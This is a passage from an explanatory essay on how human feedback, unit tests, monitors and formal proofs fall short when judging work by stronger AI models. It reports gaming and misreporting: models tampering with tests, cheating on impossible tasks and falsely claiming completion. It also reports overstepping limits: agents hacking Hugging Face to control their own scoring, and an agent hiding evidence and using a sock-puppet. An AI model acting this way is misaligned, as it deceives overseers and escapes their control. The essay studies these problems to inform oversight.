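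Leike gave another reason for optimism, arguing that a model cannot get away with much if misconduct is easier to detect than to commit and developers can make full use of a monitor as capable as the model. The first condition does not hold in Christiano's toy model with the one-way function, where detecting a cheat takes far more work than cheating, so an equally capable monitor would fail.

### Dividing the work

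People and models can also divide up the judging according to what each does well. Suppose a model is confident about 80% of its verdicts and is right on 95% of those, but on only 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 88%. If people are right on 75% of the cases it is unsure about, sending those cases to them raises the total to 91%. But if the next model is right on 80% of its uncertain cases and people are still right on 75%, sending those cases to people lowers accuracy. People would then need help to stay useful on such questions, though they remain the best source on what they want.

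Evidence from outside AI safety suggests that this risk is real. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone, although experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect. The combination usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI system, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI system was better.

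## Automatic tests and expert review of work by stronger models, 2025 to 2026

If adding a person can make judging worse, developers have a reason to leave people out wherever a program can check the answer. They now train models on automatic checks as well as human judgements, especially in programming and mathematics. Specialists still judge work that no program can check, but by 2026 models were producing proofs, software and research that even specialists found hard to judge.

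### Rewards a program can check

In programming, the usual check is a set of unit tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the output the test's author expects. In the simplest scheme, a program earns 1 point if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. *CodeMidas* (2026), for example, trains coding agents (models that edit and run code by themselves) on automatically written tests alone, with no reward model.

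Automatic tests avoid several weaknesses of human evaluators. Developers can run a test a million times for almost nothing, and its results aren't affected by fatigue, a confident tone or an invented statistic. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming trial had ten minutes to think of tests for each program, whereas a developer can spend a week on a set of tests and then use it throughout training.

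A test covers only what its author thought of. An author who believes that every fourth year is a leap year might test a leap-year function on 2023, 2024 and 2028. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 will pass these tests but be wrong about 1900 and 2100, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. If the author adds a test for 1900 with "yes" as the expected answer, a correct program will fail. Automatic testing therefore still leaves a knowledge gap, now between the model and whoever wrote the tests.

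Training can't correct for this, because under the formula in the first section, outputs with the same score keep the same relative frequencies. If a model starts out writing ten correct programs for every wrong one that passes the tests, that ratio will be the same after training, although programs that fail will become rare. On problems the model can't solve, training can reinforce only wrong programs that pass.

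Real test suites have such gaps. *CodeMidas* cites EvalPlus, a 2023 study that added tests to existing suites and found incorrect programs the original tests had missed. It also cites PatchDiff (2026), which documents incorrect patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench, the collection of real software problems that Overman and Bayati drew from.

### Tests taken from real projects

Developers can get tests in bulk from the history of real software, as the Qwen Team (2026) describes in *The Verification Horizon*. The team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, starts with a change submitted on the code-sharing site GitHub to fix a reported problem. It separates the fix from the tests that came with it and restores the code to its faulty state. The model then has to fix the problem itself. The tests must fail on the faulty code and pass on the original fix, and an agent repairs any that don't.

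This procedure shows that the tests can distinguish one broken version from one working version, but they may still accept a wrong fix or reject a good one that differs from the original. Some problem reports were only a few words long, and others referred to private discussions that the model could not read. Some tests checked something unrelated to the task or required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake, so a model that follows the instructions gets no credit on those tasks.

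To filter out bad tasks, the team built a judging agent that could read the code and run commands. They compared its verdicts with people's using the F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's positive verdicts that were right with the share of true cases it found. Its best score was about 95 out of 100 on whether the instructions were clear, but only 81 on whether the tests matched the instructions. It reached 81 only when it also had worked examples and the original fix, which showed it a correct answer. Judging the tests was harder because the agent had to work out from the code what they covered.

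Bad tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, so a task that a model always fails may be broken rather than hard. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two public benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

### Passing without solving

Unit tests check the finished code, not how the model produced it. A model can therefore pass by finding the original fix online or by altering the tests. The Qwen team removed later changes from each project's history and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it, then reviewed what its model did during training.

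| What the model did | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60% |
| Fitted its code to the visible tests | 30% | 52% |
| Searched the project's history | 21% | 57% |
| Tampered with the testing software | 8% | 41% |
| Looked for a fix elsewhere | 7% | 62% |
| Retrieved the solution itself | 4% | 72% |

These figures are associations, and a model may tamper with the testing software mainly when it is already failing. But attempts that retrieved the solution passed more often than average, so a reward based on tests alone would tend to make such attempts more common. Developers can close off known shortcuts before training starts, but the team concluded that this can't eliminate shortcuts that a model finds through its own searching, which change as the model improves.

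It therefore added a monitor that reviewed the model's actions as well as its code. With the monitor and the quality filter, the share of problems solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench, and the share solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both figures are shares of all the problems, the overall pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%. A developer who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the model had become worse, although it was solving about 50% more problems without cheating.

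This is strong evidence that better checks can turn a model from cheating to real work when it is capable of the work. But the remaining 0.56% includes only detected cheating. If the same kind of monitor both guides the training and counts the cheats, any trick it misses is counted as a clean solution. Such a count would leave out the careful cheating in the earlier example, which made up most of what remained after penalties.

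### When the goal is hard to write down

The Qwen team argues that coding agents have reversed the old rule that checking a solution is easier than producing one. The agents can now write a complicated program easily, but it is still hard to establish that the program does what people want. People often cannot state all their requirements until a program violates one. The claim is about open-ended software, not checking in general, since the rules of a sudoku, for example, are complete before anyone starts.

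According to the team, a good check must require few enough resources to use throughout training, cover what people actually want, and keep working as the model learns to exploit it. Each of the usual checks falls short on at least one of these requirements.

| Check | Cheap enough | Covers what people want | Withstands exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only partly | Fairly well |
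| Another language model as judge | Yes | Well | Poorly |
| Human specialists | No | Well | Well |

The last entry for specialists applies only to work they are competent to judge, so it is too generous if the model knows more than they do. A review by Lang and Forré's evaluator, who can read an entire proof but can't judge it, would cover what people want no better than a unit test does.

Tests can't measure whether a web page's layout looks right, so the team used a model to score features such as appearance and ease of use. A model that only read the code tended to give longer code higher scores. Length had less effect on the scores when a model opened the page in a browser and clicked through it, because extra code doesn't fix a broken button.

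The team also trained models on the reactions of people who used its coding agents, which raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. It calls users the most faithful judges because they know what they wanted. But while the users of a web shop can tell whether an order went through, most of them could not tell whether the program stores their passwords safely, so their reactions on questions like that are again naive human feedback.

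Long projects leave even more undecided in advance. For these, the team used an agent that inspects the whole program and checks it against the specification over several rounds. Training on data chosen by this agent gave better results than training on the same amount of randomly chosen data, though the team describes its verdicts as approximate.

The paper concludes that no fixed reward stays useful as a model improves, and that developers must keep rebuilding their checks. This advice is sound as long as people can find where the current checks fail. In the web shop, customers would soon complain about a broken payment page, which would lead to a new test, but nobody would have a reason to write a test for a weakness that only an attacker would notice.

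### Cheating on impossible tasks

Researchers can count some kinds of cheating without being able to check difficult code. They give the model a task with no legitimate solution, so passing the tests or reporting success shows that something is wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two such results from the developers' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples.

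The two rates measure different things, so they don't show which model is more honest. Both come from tasks designed so that a model can only fail or cheat, and would be poor estimates of cheating in everyday use. Bowkis and colleagues treat these results as the extreme case of a pattern in which cheating gets worse as tasks get harder. This pattern is expected from the calculation at the end of the first section, because training can't reward an honest solution if the model never finds one.

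Cheating can also extend beyond the task to the process that scores it. Christiano and Wiblin recount that agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, and ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation.

### What a formal proof certifies

Mathematics has a much stronger check than unit tests. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof in full detail. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and what has already been proved. A proof can cover every whole number, rather than only the thousand inputs on which a program was tested.

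People can rely on a proof checked in Lean without understanding it. Lean's kernel checks a proof just as reliably when it runs to 100,000 lines and uses ideas that no mathematician has seen. Lean therefore comes close to removing the knowledge gap for the steps of an argument. Christiano's accelerator design, with its inscrutable argument about physics, would be much less of a dilemma if people could check the argument this way.

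Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what its author claims. For example, a number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Whether any odd number is perfect has been an open question for centuries. If someone writes the definition in Lean but forgets to exclude the number itself, no number above 1 is perfect. The divisors of 6, for instance, now add up to 12. Lean will then accept a very short proof that no odd number above 1 is perfect, and although each step is valid, the proof does not answer the original question.

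A mathematician could find this mistake in a minute by trying the definition on 6. A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so formal proof leaves much less for people to check. The reduction is smaller in fields where the statement depends on a long chain of other definitions, any of which might be slightly wrong. Someone who doesn't know the field may not be able to spot the error, and testing the definitions on familiar cases misses mistakes that affect only other cases.

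Checking every step matters because a false proof can look right. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Feldman and Karbasi as an example of models producing compelling but false proofs. Checking by hand could also take too long. If models wrote 500 manuscripts and a specialist needed a week for each, the work would take almost ten years. With a Lean proof, the specialist can spend the time on the statement and definitions, and on whether the result is new or interesting, which Lean doesn't assess.

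Christiano argued in November that the advances AI had produced in mathematics during October surpassed those of the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. He wondered what would happen if the same happened in machine learning, which he considers similar but messier. The difference matters a great deal for checking, because a proof kernel can verify a theorem about a learning algorithm but can't verify that a trained model is safe to release.

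### Research on which specialists disagree

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, examine what happens if AI agents take over research on making their successors safe. Some of this work, such as writing code for an experiment, has clear standards of success, and they call it crisp. Other tasks are fuzzy, and reasonable specialists may disagree about the right answer. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a picture contains a bus, even though they would struggle to explain how they know. The paper is about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

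The research would ultimately produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Because researchers can't measure this by giving a dangerous model a chance to do serious harm, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well it applies to the new model. Two specialists can disagree on that judgment even if they agree on every experimental result.

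The argument holds even if no agent sabotages the research, because agents trained on flawed human judgements of fuzzy work will make the mistakes that reviewers miss. People make mistakes in research too. Bowkis and colleagues cite the belief of nineteenth-century physicists in an invisible medium that carried light waves. Experiments eventually corrected that belief, but a mistaken safety assessment may not be corrected in time, because the first clear evidence against it could be a catastrophe.

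They expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to find than those in human research. Approval has shaped AI-written research more strongly, so the errors that remain are likely to be convincing. Some would also be unlike human errors. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might not think to look for this, because a human researcher would be unlikely to do it. Agents also produce more work than people do, which puts pressure on reviewers to read faster.

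Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all depend on the same theory of how such models behave. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let each study give a reassuring result 90% of the time if the model is safe and 30% of the time if it is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent reassuring results make it $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times as likely that the model is safe as that it is scheming. If there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and if in that case every study reassures regardless of the truth, the odds become

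$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1} \approx 4.1$$

The chance that the model is scheming is then about 19% instead of about 1 in 59,000. Ten more reassuring studies would raise it to 32%. Twenty studies of a safe model should produce one or two false alarms, so complete agreement suggests that something is wrong with the studies.

The 10% is known in this example, but in practice researchers may not know which assumptions their studies share. Agents that are copies of one model also share training and blind spots, in addition to the assumptions they share with people. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be dependent even if every pair in it is independent, so comparing papers two at a time would not be enough.

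### Two ways of training for fuzzy work

One way around the problem is to train agents on related tasks that people can score and hope the skill carries over. For example, agents might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then use that skill to design better ones. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agents learn to predict the results of bad tests. Someone still has to judge the agents' work on the fuzzy task to find out whether the skill carried over, unless researchers come to understand generalisation well enough to predict it.

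The other way is scalable oversight, which the previous section described. Breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions may still leave some that specialists disagree on, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking it up is useful as long as the smaller questions are easier than the original. Putting the answers together is harder, because debate treats a conclusion as the end of a chain of deductions, while a safety assessment combines many uncertain estimates that may all be wrong for the same reason.

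They suggest testing new methods on tasks that are easy for specialists but hard for other people, much as in Cotra's sandwiching. They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen so that another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about. But if the original conclusions were mistaken, people would depend on the agents' judgment of what to keep.

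The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many of current models' errors are still fairly easy to catch. They also suggest testing agents on research projects that people have already finished, provided the results are too recent for the agents to have learned them in training.

The people who did the original work would be close to ideal reviewers, because they have already worked on the same questions. Even if they caught every error, that would be little evidence of how often less prepared reviewers would be fooled, and no evidence about results in areas where no person has done the work first.

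Some parts of alignment research can be scored. Bowkis and colleagues mention agents that already work to improve one such score, performance gap recovered. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, this was the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the larger model's full ability that the larger model closed. Researchers can calculate it because they have correct answers that they hold back. Agents may therefore make real progress on failures that people know how to measure. The argument for caution applies once agents begin to choose the measures, because a flaw in a measure would affect every later study that tries to improve the score on it.

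### Christiano on the limits of RLHF

Christiano, who posed the informed oversight problem in 2016 and helped to invent RLHF, told BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, and other reporters in October 2026 that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point". He had by then joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but he was speaking for himself. He thought it unclear which alternative would succeed, or when, and put the chance that his own centre's research would succeed closer to 10% than to 50%. He also expected people to lose track of large parts of AI development, so that they would have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems.

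In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public lectures in Toronto, and opened them by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He argued first that developers reward models for high scores in training, and that the models increasingly cheat to get them. 80,000 Hours wrote in its summary of the lectures that models penalised for cheating "sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly rather than stop", and that none of the available remedies is reliable yet.

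Christiano's main example was the July incident. According to his account, as reported in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), the agents discovered that cheating was the quickest way to finish their tasks, then realised they would be penalised if evaluators found out. They broke into Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them, and within a week they were giving themselves high scores.

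Cotra predicted this behaviour in 2022, when she argued that correction would select for misconduct that evaluators don't detect. A single incident can't show what the same agents would have done without the threat of a penalty. The Qwen team also found that honest work can increase greatly after a model's conduct is checked. These outcomes fit the earlier example, in which penalties increased both honest work and careful cheating.

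Another of his examples involved an expert reviewer. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent published malicious code and then had to deal with the software's maintainer. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and helped persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. Maintainers know their software well, and reviewing other people's changes is a large part of their job. But they judge a change partly by what other users say about it, and here the agent had fabricated that evidence.

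Christiano also said that models can notice when someone is testing them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. Field quotes Hinton, who hosted the lectures, as saying of RLHF that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

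### How soon the limits will matter

A year earlier, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had given a more favourable view of current models. Writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he judged most of them "pretty well aligned", despite some issues. He asked whether he would trust Claude 3 Opus or an average person more to decide things according to what each would want after long reflection. He thought it was close, but that he would probably choose Claude.

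If he is right, training that relied heavily on human feedback produced a model whose values were about as good as an ordinary person's, which would be a considerable success for a method with such obvious flaws. His assessment rests on behaviour that people were able to evaluate, so it is weaker evidence about work beyond their understanding. He wrote it before the incidents of 2026, and he was already very worried about future models. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that by September 2026 he put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He therefore disagreed with Christiano much more about how well present methods have worked than about whether they will keep working.

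Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, disagrees with the larger warning. He accepts that AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse, but according to Antena 3 he sees no credible scenario in which humanity dies out in the near term. Someone who shares that view can still expect RLHF to fail on difficult work. A model that writes unsound research papers or insecure software would do a lot of damage even without taking over.

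Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who shares many of Christiano's fears, thinks the crucial question for many sceptics is whether an incident like the one in July could grow until people could not reverse it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he lists reasons it might not. A model that has secured its high score might have no further use for the computers it controls. It might hold back because going further was too risky, or people might notice in time. Turner made a related point, that training on reward need not produce a model that pursues reward above everything else.

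Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to be useful for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's (2026) summary of their interview, *Paul Christiano*. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. People would then have to decide whether to trust that solution, and Bowkis and colleagues think people are likely to get this kind of fuzzy judgement wrong.
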